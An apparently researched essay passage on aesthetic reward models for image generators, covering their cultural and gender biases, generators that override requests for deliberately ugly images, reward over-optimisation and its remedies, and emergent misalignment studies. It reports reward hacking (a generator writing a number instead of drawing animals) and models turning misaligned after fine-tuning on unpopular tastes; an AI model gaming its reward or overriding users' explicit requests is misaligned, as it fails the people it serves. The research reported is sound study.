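| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

European sculpture and furniture scored almost exactly as badly as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania. At the European objects' rate, we would expect 0.16 works from those regions to reach 6.5, so finding none is very weak evidence of a difference. At the lower cut-off of 6, we would expect about two, and chance alone would produce none about one time in seven. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score, although Western critics have admired it for centuries. Photographs of vases against a grey background apparently score badly regardless of where the vases come from.

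Flat pictures are a better test of cultural bias than objects. None of the Chinese and Indian paintings in the Asian department or the illustrated manuscripts in the Islamic department reached 6.5. This fits a Western bias better than the results for objects do, but it is not conclusive, because an ink landscape on brown silk differs from a Hokusai print in colour and contrast as well as in origin. Western origin also didn't guarantee a high score, since only 13 of the 60,889 drawings and prints passed. A fair comparison would match pictures from different cultures for medium, colour and subject, which the audit did not do.

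### One Picasso in 762

The object problem does not arise in a second collection, 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, mostly by Western artists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The predictor strongly favoured recognisable scenes. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of Paris streets, 208 passed by scoring 6.5 or more, as did 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. Only one of 762 works by Picasso passed, and none of the 479 by Salvador Dalí or the 107 by Andy Warhol. On the published figures, Cortès and Blanchard painted less than 0.5% of the collection but about 16% of the works that passed.

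Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. That seems too narrow, since about 5% of Impressionist works passed, against 6% of Realist ones, and a Hokusai wave doesn't look like a photograph. The predictor seems to give high scores to attractive views of recognisable places and people, whatever the style of painting. Danto guessed that people polled about their favourite paintings were describing the pictures on calendars, which would fit these results quite well too.

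The cut-off affects how serious the bias looks. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion used images that scored 5 or more. Picasso's median is 5.51, so most of his works would have qualified. Abstract paintings have a median of 4.94, so more than half would have failed, as would most works in the Islamic department and most European sculpture. The cut-off of 6.5 is more relevant to researchers who use the highest-scoring images to refine a trained generator.

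### Women, men and captions

The LAION-Aesthetics dataset contains about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. Taylor and colleagues checked which words appeared more often than chance in the captions of images that scored above 6.5. Words for women appeared more often than chance, in 15,706 captions, while words for men appeared less often. Words for LGBTQ people were also less common than expected, with "gay" in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians did better than those that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

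Captions are a rough guide to what pictures show. Pictures with "white" in their captions also did badly, but the word must often describe a wall or a dress. The difference between women and men is harder to attribute to the captions, because they use the two words in much the same way. Taylor and colleagues connect it with the "male gaze", the tradition of painting women to please a male viewer. The audit can't show whether the predictor responds to the women themselves or to the soft light and careful poses that photographers often give them.

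Controlled images can separate these possibilities. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used images designed to vary little besides race or gender, and found that both predicted reward models' scores. The differences followed the make-up of real populations, which suggests that the models reward whatever is most common. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) objects that earlier audits had not isolated an attribute's effect within a single image. It examines the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and concludes that they favour fidelity rather than a demographic group. It is fairly clear that scores can differ between groups, but the cause is disputed.

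### Asking for an ugly picture

A scoring model can also hold the taste of the majority against a user who wants something else. A photographer might want a blurred, badly lit picture to convey panic, and a cartoonist might want ugly colours. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether image generators and scoring models respect such requests. The experiment worked as follows:

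1. They took 300 ordinary image captions.
2. For each, they drew two to four features at random from a list of 12, such as lighting, colour and detail. They looked up how VisionReward's guidelines for human raters describe a bad result on each feature.
3. A language model rewrote the caption to ask for those results on purpose.
4. Each generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption.
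5. An AI judge decided which of the two better matched the rewritten caption.

A generator succeeded if the judge chose the image made from the rewritten caption. This test was lenient, since even a slight difference in the right direction counted.

| Generator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 99.0% |
| Flux Krea | 78.3% |
| SDXL | 71.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% |
| The same, trained with PickScore | 68.7% |
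| PrefFlux | 59.7% |
| Playground | 58.0% |
| Flux Dev | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | 36.3% |

DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained further to produce images people like, failed on about 64% of requests. Flux Dev already failed on 44%, so the extra training can account for only about 20 percentage points. When Guo and colleagues gave DanceFlux a suitably ugly image from Nano Banana along with the unconventional caption, it still made the image more conventional, raising the image's HPSv3 score by 3.13 points on average, compared with 2.18 for Flux Krea.

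Preference training doesn't always have this effect. PrefFlux, which was also trained on preferences, did slightly better than Flux Dev, and training Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore made no statistically significant difference to its success rate. Flux Krea also had preference training, and it did best of the Flux models. Guo and colleagues suggest that its training was light or did not aim at a general average. Its developers had complained that averaging people's tastes produces a compromise that makes nobody happy. The results therefore count against heavy training towards an average taste more than against aesthetic training in general.

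### Picking the better match

Guo and colleagues also gave the scoring models pairs of images with the unconventional caption and checked whether each model scored the judge's chosen image higher. They left out ties. In the table, CLIP-L and BLIP-L were not trained on human preferences.

| Model | Agrees with the judge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
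| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The percentages are easy to misread because one of the two possible answers was right far more often than the other. Guo and colleagues also report F1 scores, which take into account the kinds of error a model makes. CLIP-L's percentage and F1 score together imply that the unconventional image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. A program that always chose the unconventional image would therefore do about as well as CLIP-L.

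AUROC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model favors the unconventional image more strongly in a pair where the judge chose that image than in a pair where the judge chose the ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. By this measure, CLIP-L does better than guessing and HPSv3 does worse.

ImageReward, whose developers started from BLIP, has an AUROC of 0.709, against 0.888 for BLIP-L. Training on people's preferences seems to have made its scores less faithful to unusual captions. HPSv3 and CLIP-L are a worse comparison for isolating the effect of preference training, because HPSv3's developers started from a different model, Qwen2-VL, which is not in the table.

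The answers also depend on an AI judge, whose choices matched those of another model, GPT-5-Chat, on 85.3% of pairs. No artist wrote the captions or said which picture they had wanted. The experiment tests adherence to written instructions, which is only part of respecting someone's taste.

A second test doesn't rely on the judge to decide which image is correct. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and used Nano Banana to make them look angry, fearful or sad, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then checked whether each scoring model preferred the edited image when the caption described the negative emotion. HPSv3 did so only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence of a bias, which Guo and colleagues call "toxic positivity", because HPSv3 usually chose the happy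 face even when the caption described a negative emotion.

### The low score of *The Scream*

Guo and colleagues also had scoring models rate famous artworks, with factual captions written by an AI. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical attractive AI images score between 10 and 15. The painting scored about 2.3 standard deviations below the average for the ordinary images from Nano Banana (mean 12.1, standard deviation 2.98). In a larger test of about 10,000 artworks, some scoring models rated the art below pictures from DALL-E mini, a crude early generator.

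The comparison is weaker than it looks because preference scores are only relative, so a 5 for one caption and a 12 for another may not be comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 6.9 points would mean that 99.9% of people prefer the average Nano Banana picture to *The Scream*. Nobody has tested that prediction, but it is surely wrong.

There is also a domain gap, meaning that the models may be unreliable on paintings because their developers built them to judge AI-generated images. Guo and colleagues give three replies:

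- Modern generators can imitate these styles, so the scores indicate how a model would treat the imitations.
- If a model can't recognise important art because of the gap, that failure is itself a bias.
- Whatever the cause, a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid such styles.

The second reply uses the word "bias" too broadly, since a model can fail to learn about paintings without its raters having disliked them. The third is the most convincing, because the generator receives the same low reward either way. But it depends on an AI imitation of Munch scoring as badly as the real painting, and the imitation might have the smooth finish that these models reward.

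### Do the scorers just do their job?

A developer could object that these models work as intended, since most people want attractive pictures and HPSv2's instructions to annotators favoured them. Guo and colleagues largely agree. They don't regard the results as technical failures, and they accept that a general preference exists as a statistical average and can be a reasonable default. But they argue that it should not override what a user explicitly asks for. This distinction is a good one, because someone who asks for "a dog" probably wants a nice picture of a dog, but someone who asks for a frightening picture of war has already ruled out a pleasant one.

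Guo and colleagues also question whose taste the models average. About 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers then discarded most pairs on which annotators disagreed. Guo and colleagues argue that unconventional tastes would show up in those disagreements. The resulting scores are closer to the taste of young adults who agree with artists and with each other than to the taste of humanity as a whole.

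They also describe a risk of "reversed alignment", in which people adapt to the system's taste instead of the system adapting to theirs. Their experiments didn't measure this, but the research on exposure makes it plausible.

### Age, gender and education

General models that accept images, which developers increasingly use as judges, have their own aesthetic preferences. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 438 people who rated 31,220 images. The models classified each image's technical quality and aesthetic appeal as positive, normal or negative, and selected which of eight emotional responses it evoked. Li and colleagues then measured which group of raters each model's answers resembled most.

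In judgements of aesthetic appeal, 17 of the 19 models were closest to women, 17 to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education. In a smaller test on 11,723 artworks, five of seven models were closest to people with a bachelor's degree and five to Europeans.

These counts show which group came first but not by how much. A model could also resemble one group most because that group's ratings were less noisy. The models are old, so the judges developers use today may most resemble different groups.

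The finding that most models matched women's opinions best is compatible with the "male gaze" in the LAION audit. The audit concerns who appears in high-scoring pictures, not whose opinions a model matches, and women may well also like pictures of women.

Telling a model the viewer's demographic group did not reliably bring its answers closer to that group's. In Li and colleagues' emotion task, 17 models matched women best when the prompt didn't specify a group. When prompts began with a phrase such as "As a female", 17 matched men best. Adding gender lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's similarity to women's reported emotions by 0.378 and raised its similarity to men's by only 0.027. Its answers seem to have shifted from a fairly good estimate for viewers in general to a stereotype of women. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicted fear more often for women, the young and the less educated. In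 the one model family tested at many sizes, the larger versions' answers changed less when the prompt named a group.

### Do models converge on beauty itself?

The evidence so far suggests that scoring models reflect the tastes of particular groups of people. In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) argues that neural networks also learn something objective about beauty. Earlier research suggests that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different data. Rusnak asked whether this similarity is greater for beautiful images.

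The method compares which pictures two models represent as most similar to a given image. For a photograph of a beach, if six pictures appear in both models' top ten, the models represent the beach more similarly than if only two do. Rusnak compared several versions of CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and found more overlap for beautiful images than for unattractive or middling ones. Rusnak infers that beauty has a "realist basis" and is not only a social construction, though people still play a part in perceiving and creating it.

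The pictures that people like are also the ones on which these models agree, even though nobody trained the models to recognise beauty. If taste were arbitrary, there would be no obvious reason for this overlap.

But the labels come from AVA, the same photography contest site that supplied 60% of the LAION predictor's training images. "Beautiful" here means that the site's users gave a photograph high marks, so the result can't show that the models agree more about what the Himba or eighteenth-century Parisians would find beautiful.

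Shared training data could also produce the agreement. As far as we know, the models weren't trained on the contest ratings, but they learned from pictures that people had chosen to take, keep and put online. Rusnak points out that people filter those pictures by beauty. The web therefore has many well-composed sunsets and relatively few dull snapshots. Two models trained on thousands of sunsets may learn to sort them in similar ways, but differ on unusual, badly framed pictures because they have had few examples to learn from. They would then agree more about beautiful images even if beauty were entirely a matter of fashion.

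Rusnak treats this filtering as part of the explanation, because people's shared pursuit of beauty would give the models something real to learn. This is reasonable, but it makes the evidence for objective beauty much weaker. A culture that filtered its photographs by another standard might produce models that agreed most about pictures meeting that standard.

Clarity is another possible cause. Photographs with low marks may be blurred or cluttered, which makes it harder for any model to tell what they show. Two models could agree about a sharp picture of a single bird simply because the bird is easy to recognize.

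Researchers could test these explanations against each other. Product photographs on white backgrounds are extremely common online and usually clear, but few people find them beautiful. If models agree about them as much as about sunsets, familiarity or clarity probably explains the agreement. A harder test would train models on images that nobody selected, such as frames from cameras recording at random times, and use ratings from people in several cultures. If the models still agreed more about beautiful images than about others matched for subject and sharpness, Rusnak's case would be much stronger.

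Even that result would not give an AI a standard of taste, because models can represent pictures in the same way and score them differently. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in the LAION predictor would leave its representation of pictures unchanged but make it rank nearly every Picasso above nearly every Cortès.

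## What happens when a system is optimised hard for an aesthetic score?

A biased aesthetic score does more harm when developers train a generator to raise it than when they only use it to rank existing pictures, because the generator makes more of whatever the scoring model overrates. Ranking may put a Cortès above a Picasso, but the harm is limited because neither painting changes.

### The objective and its penalty

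A generator trained on the score alone could soon lose the ability to make anything but high-scoring pictures. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which developers of language models also use. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

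average score − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how differently the new model and the original spread their probability over possible images. To calculate it, we divide the probability the new model gives each image it makes by the probability the original gave that image, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the models are identical. If the new model makes only half of the original's images, each twice as often as before, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

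The number β determines how heavily divergence is penalised. If β is 0.5, training that raises the average score by 1 point at a divergence of 1.5 improves the objective by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Training further, to a gain of 1.2 points at a divergence of 2.5, would change the objective by 1.2 − 1.25 = −0.05, which is worse than not training.

The best possible generator under this objective multiplies each image's original probability by e^(score ÷ β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β at 0.5, scoring 1 point more than another image raises an image's probability relative to the other by a factor of about 7.4. Because the formula uses only the score and the original probability, the penalty does not favour a lovely picture over an overrated one if the two are equal on both.

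### If the errors were random

Suppose an image's score is its true appeal, meaning how much people would actually like it, plus a random error. The two are independent and follow bell curves with the same variance. When an image scores 4 points above average, high appeal and a lucky error are equally good explanations, so the best guess is that each contributed half. The image is probably only 2 points better than average. In general:

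expected appeal = score × variance of appeal ÷ (variance of appeal + variance of error)

Here both appeal and score are measured from the average. If the error had three times the variance of the appeal, the same image would be only 1 point better.

The table shows what happens if a developer generates many images and keeps the one with the highest score. Both variances are 1.

| Images generated | Average score of the winner | Average appeal of the winner |
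|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The images' appeal improves by half as much as their score, so searching harder still helps. The KL penalty doesn't change this proportion. With β at 1, the best generator's images score 2 points higher on average and are 1 point more appealing. Lowering β to 0.5 doubles these gains to 4 points and 2 points.

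### Why real failures are worse

In practice, pictures can become worse than they were before training. Errors in the score can explain this if they are larger for some images than for others, but not if they are random and constant in size. Wang and colleagues point out that strong optimisation pushes a generator towards outputs that were rare in the scoring model's training data. The scores of these outputs can depend mostly on superficial features that accompanied quality in that data.

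An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 999 images in 1,000 are ordinary and behave as before, and the other one is strange. Strange images are on average 3 points less appealing than ordinary ones, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1.

| Images that score above | Share that are strange | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.7 |
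| 6 | 57% | 0.0 |
| 8 | 99.8% | −2.3 |

A developer who checked the images scoring above 3 would find them good and rarely see a strange one. When the threshold is 8, nearly all the images are strange and most are unpleasant. Yudkowsky's encryption device exploits a formula for beauty in much the same way, because nobody had such an option in mind when they judged the formula.

Another weakness of the LAION predictor is that its weighted sum ignores the prompt. The sum is highest when CLIP's numbers are in proportion to the weights. In the earlier example, with weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of 5, the highest-scoring image has the numbers 0.83 and −0.55 and scores 8.6. Those numbers are the same whether someone asks for a teapot or a thunderstorm, so training a generator hard on the score pushes it towards making more similar pictures.

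### The first warnings

In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when language models are optimised hard for a learned score. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised for a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the large model's score roughly followed d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models, and a and b depend on the reward models. With a at 1 and b at 0.1, for example, the score peaks when d is 5 and returns to its starting value when d is 10. Larger reward models and more training data postponed the fall. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping the optimisation early.

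In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called DDPO to train Stable Diffusion. One reward was the LAION aesthetic score. Another came from a vision-language model that checked whether a picture showed the right number of animals, and the generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing that many. The same year, Kevin Clark and colleagues introduced DRaFT, which follows the score's gradient back through the generator. When they trained a generator too long on the aesthetic score, its pictures lost much of their variety.

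### Higher scores, fewer excellent pictures

Most experiments on image generators detect over-optimisation with held-out scores, which come from scoring models not used in training. These scores are also proxies and can miss the damage. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually good evidence of this because it also includes human judgements.

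They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to raise its HPSv2.1 score, using four methods. These included ReFL, which Xu and colleagues had used with ImageReward, and DanceGRPO, which was also used to train DanceFlux, the generator that so often made pictures prettier than requested when the prompt was deliberately ugly. Ten trained annotators, supervised by three experts, then graded pictures for 500 prompts as excellent, good, pass or fail, with five people judging each prompt.

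| Generator | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 8.7% | 3.9% |

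All four methods raised the training score and both held-out scores, but people rated fewer of the pictures as excellent. A developer who watched only the scores would have thought the training was working.

A smaller share of excellent grades doesn't prove that the average grade fell, and for DRaFT-LV the difference is slight. HPSv2.1 also measures general preference, including how well a picture fits its prompt, so this doesn't test an aesthetic predictor alone. But the damage fits known biases in the scoring models. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 overrates reddish pictures, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Such models also tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. DanceGRPO's pictures often had too much gloss and harsh bright edges.

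### Aesthetic scores of 6 and 7

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly on a LAION-type aesthetic score. They stopped training with each method when the score reached about 6, up from 5.5, and compared the results on other measures. The last column shows how different the generator's pictures look from one another. SGPO is Yan and colleagues' own method.

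| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.51 | 0.280 | 0.916 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.266 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.273 | 0.723 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.261 | 0.676 | 0.517 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 0.279 | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.278 | 0.998 | 0.653 |

With TDPO, a gain of about half a point came with a large loss of variety and a much lower ImageReward score. B2Diff reached nearly the same aesthetic score with little sign of damage on these measures, so the damage depends on the method as well as the score. When Yan and colleagues trained for longer, SGPO held up well until the aesthetic score reached about 7 and then got slightly worse. Some rival methods did visible damage at 6, so 7 is not a safe limit for aesthetic training in general. A score of 7 is also far above that of ordinary pictures, since very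 few web images reach even 6.5.

The same failure can occur without any training. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) left a one-step version of FLUX unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which it makes a picture, over 500 rounds, to raise the LAION aesthetic score of animal pictures. When nothing restrained the search, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily as the aesthetic score rose, and the animals began to look like cartoons. The model could already make these pictures, but would hardly ever have made them from ordinary noise.

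As a remedy, Hwang and colleagues penalise noise that stops looking random. The numbers in the noise should average about 0, their squares should average about 1, and they should form no pattern. With this penalty, the aesthetic score and the held-out scores were all higher than with rival penalties. However, no people judged the pictures, and a search of 500 rounds may be too short to find overrated pictures that ordinary-looking noise can produce.

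### People nobody asked for

Over-optimisation can also change what a picture shows. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the score from DiNa-LRM, their model of general preference. At first the held-out PickScore rose with the training score. Later it levelled off or fell, and the generator sometimes added people to scenes when the prompt hadn't mentioned any. It also drifted towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for realism. The examples come from step 780 of training.

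Liu and colleagues noticed that their scoring model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them. This may accurately reflect taste, since many people may prefer a harbour with a fisherman to an empty one. But someone who asks for an empty harbour for a book cover still needs an empty one, even if people generally like to see a fisherman.

### What the KL penalty achieves

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared training with and without a KL penalty. The generators they trained on preference scores tended to repeat a few styles, colours and layouts. The penalty slowed both this narrowing and the rise in the score. At similar scores, pictures from the two kinds of run showed similar faults. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty and limits on the size of each update delayed the problems.

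We would expect this from the formula for the best generator, which raises the probability of overrated pictures and good ones by the same factor if their scores are equal. The penalty protects against pictures the original model almost never made. But adding a person to a landscape or making a photograph look slightly more like an illustration is not unusual for a generator, so it adds little divergence.

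Liang and colleagues judged the similarity by looking at the pictures and report no ratings by other people. Their result is more convincing because it agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier one for language models. A penalty is still useful because it slows the damage, which gives developers more time to notice it and stop.

### Using several scores at once

If one scoring model overrates dark pictures and another overrates bright ones, training a generator on both reduces the reward for either error. Liang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined a human-preference score with GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. When trained on GenEval alone, their generator drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding the preference score restored the backgrounds.

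The improvement came with lower individual scores. After the same number of training rounds, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.364 on HPSv2.1 when trained on that score alone, but 0.313 when trained on three scores together. Its GenEval result fell from 0.976 to 0.924. With enough training the shortcuts returned, so Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame part of the problem on adding the scores up and pushing every prompt towards the same high total. The best possible picture of a grey pebble may score lower than a mediocre picture of a sunset, so a generator trained to reach the sunset's score with a pebble can get closer only by exploiting errors in the scoring. Ba and colleagues also blame weak scoring models. In their tests, two models called HP and ICT predicted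 people's choices 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. Ba's group developed HP and ICT and collected one of the two test datasets, so the gap may be smaller in other tests.

Their remedy works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the generator makes 50 pictures, and all four models score them.
2. The program keeps the pictures that no other picture beats. One picture beats another if it scores at least as well on every model and better on at least one.
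3. Training moves the scores of other pictures for that prompt towards the scores of these winners.
4. A vision-language model looks for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the program drops the scoring model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.
5. Training continues with the stronger scoring models, using better pictures as targets when the generator finds them.

Ten annotators compared the new method's pictures with those of other methods on 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's pictures to the untrained generator's 76% of the time, and to those of a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four scores 80% of the time. So training on the weighted sum seems to have done no better than not training at all, although this comparison is indirect. Training on HP alone did better, losing to the new method only 61% of the time, so one good scoring model may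 work better than a mixture of good and bad ones.

Even with the new method, only 17% of pictures improved on all four scores, while 2.4% got worse on all four. Using several scores also can't remove an error that all the scoring models share. If they all overrate smooth skin, the pictures that no other picture beats will tend to have smooth skin.

### Rewarding a difference between scores

Shen and colleagues' remedy, SRPO, uses the scoring model to score the same picture twice, once with a phrase such as "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with a phrase such as "CG Render". The reward is the first score minus the second, which cancels out some of the model's biases.

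Suppose a picture scores 0.30 with the first phrase and 0.27 with the second, for a reward of 0.03. A red tint might raise both scores by 0.02, which would leave the reward unchanged. More natural skin texture might raise only the first score and so increase the reward.

In this experiment, annotators rated 29.4% of the pictures from the generator they liked best as excellent overall, compared with 5.3% for the original FLUX. For aesthetics alone, the share rose from 9.8% to 40.5%. That generator's average HPSv2.1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at 0.289, while the other methods raised the score.

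Part of SRPO's success may come from choosing a better goal, since it trained the generator to be realistic and annotators graded realism as well as aesthetics. Someone has to choose the phrases, and different phrases would produce a different taste. The method also depends on the scoring model recognising the words. "Cyberpunk" was rare in the scoring model's training data, and using it gave pictures with grid-like marks and little overall improvement. A bias that affects one phrase more than the other doesn't cancel out, so if the model associates realism with blurred backgrounds, SRPO will reward blur.

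An aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt needs a different comparison, so Shen and colleagues subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy of the picture. They report that this also reduces the damage, but their only evidence is sample pictures.

### Restricting which steps learn

Generators settle a picture's layout in the early steps of noise removal and its colour and texture in the late ones. Several remedies therefore apply the reward only at some of these steps. Shen and colleagues trained one generator on the first quarter of the noise levels, one on the last quarter and one on all of them, with PickScore as the reward. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked the worst picture if any looked too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. They marked pictures from the generator trained on the last quarter much more often.

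SGPO also restrains the late steps. Yan and colleagues use the aesthetic score only in the middle steps, and reward the last steps for staying close to what the original model would have made. They disagree with Shen and colleagues about the early steps. They think the picture is too unformed then for the score to be informative, so they reward the generator for moving away from pure noise. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding known noise to a finished picture, so they can subtract most of it and score a clear image even at an early step. Both positions make sense because the techniques differ.

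Yan and colleagues also ran a user study, in which people generally preferred SGPO's pictures to those from the original generators and other training methods. The study used PickScore as the reward, so it doesn't show how people would rate pictures from a generator trained on an aesthetic score. Restraining the late steps should help most with gloss and colour. It would presumably help less with an unwanted fisherman, who appears earlier, while the generator is still settling the layout.

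### Stopping early and asking people again

Early stopping is simple and works with any of the other remedies, but developers need to know when to stop. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that held-out scores can be a poor guide, since PickScore and ImageReward were still above their starting values after people had begun giving fewer excellent grades. Ba and colleagues' automatic inspector is a possible substitute. They used GPT-4o, which agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. But someone had to show it what early damage looked like for each scoring model, and it may miss new kinds of damage. Stopping early also limits the improvement, because the scoring model still contains the errors that caused the damage.

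Fresh human ratings can correct those errors. If people rate the glossy pictures that a trained generator makes, the next scoring model can learn to score them lower. Language-model developers have worked this way for years. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their reward models on new comparisons about once a week. For images, HPSv3++ used new comparisons to update a scoring model, but that is different from repeatedly rating the pictures produced by optimising against it. It is unclear how many rounds an image generator would need, or whether the errors would shrink each time.

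Exposure can also affect the new ratings, since people who have spent a year looking at glossy pictures may have come to like gloss or grown sick of it.

### A faulty predictor or an unstable taste?

When people dislike the pictures that a scoring model rates highest, either the model was wrong about their taste or their taste changed. The experiments mostly suggest that the model was wrong. In Shen and colleagues' study, the same panel compared the original and the trained generators, so a change in taste can't explain why the trained ones got fewer excellent grades. The tints are further evidence, because HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all learned from people's choices, yet they overrate three different things. If people always preferred more red, PickScore should have learned that too.

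This failure can happen even when people's taste is perfectly steady, as with the machine that kept adding colour because people liked their photographs slightly richer. If the rated photographs range from dull to slightly rich, the ratings only rise with colour, and a model that continues the trend will give its highest scores to glaring pictures.

Some failures have more to do with the score developers choose. A score for single pictures can't measure how tedious a thousand similar ones would be, even if people would enjoy any one of them. Training on an average score could also please the majority more and more while giving the minority nothing it likes, and predicting the average more accurately wouldn't fix that.

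None of this shows that human taste is stable under optimisation. The annotators saw each picture briefly and rated it once. A generator with a perfect model of first impressions might still produce pictures that people love at first and can't stand a few weeks later, just as the students liked Kinkade's cottages less the more they saw them. To find out, researchers would have to choose pictures by people's own ratings instead of a model's, hang them in those people's homes, and ask them to rate the pictures again later. If the pictures with the highest first ratings lost their appeal faster than the others, the problem would be using first impressions as a target, and a better scoring model wouldn't fix it.

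## Are an AI's aesthetic preferences connected to its other values?

An AI could have excellent taste and still treat people badly. Musk's claim that an AI that cares about truth, beauty and curiosity "will care about us" depends on a link between taste and conduct inside the AI. Researchers have found one such link in language models, but in experiments that made the models worse.

### Unpopular taste and harmful answers

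Emergent misalignment is when fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on one narrow kind of example makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model also began suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the taste of models that already had this problem. Models trained on medical disinformation, lies or cheating tended to favour art, music and surroundings that are generally unpopular. They were also much more willing to state a preference at all. Woodruff then tested whether the link also runs from taste to conduct:

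1. Woodruff selected some unpopular preferences in visual art, music, colour, architecture and atmosphere, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 for more.
2. A language model wrote short conversations in which a user asks about taste and the assistant states one of these preferences. The instructions never mentioned harm.
3. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the conversations.
4. The fine-tuned model answered Betley and colleagues' test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

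*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on harmless examples of an assistant expressing aesthetic preferences. In samples, the assistant likes out-of-tune recorder solos and admires Soviet-era housing blocks. After this training, an average of 15.9% of the model's answers were misaligned.

To find the cause, Woodruff trained another model on popular preferences, stated in the same contexts and with the same force. This model gave far fewer misaligned answers, so teaching an assistant to express preferences did not by itself explain the harm. Woodruff then used four more datasets, with longer answers that explained the preference, and varied how popular the preference was and how strongly it was stated. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the assistant stated them mildly and gave reasons. Results were similar for another model,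 Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

These comparisons are good evidence that something about unpopular taste matters, but "unpopular" covers several things. Woodruff checked unpopularity by asking language models, not people. In Tan and colleagues' test of what the models had learned, the unpopular choices include *Sharknado*, escargot, the smell of sewage and the novelist Stephenie Meyer, whose *Twilight* books were bestsellers. These range from disgusting to merely unfashionable, and escargot is a delicacy.

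### Replications

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with three training runs per model and found no emergent misalignment from popular preferences. Unpopular preferences had a smaller effect in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen than in GPT-4.1. Woodruff was one of the researchers, so the replication was not independent.

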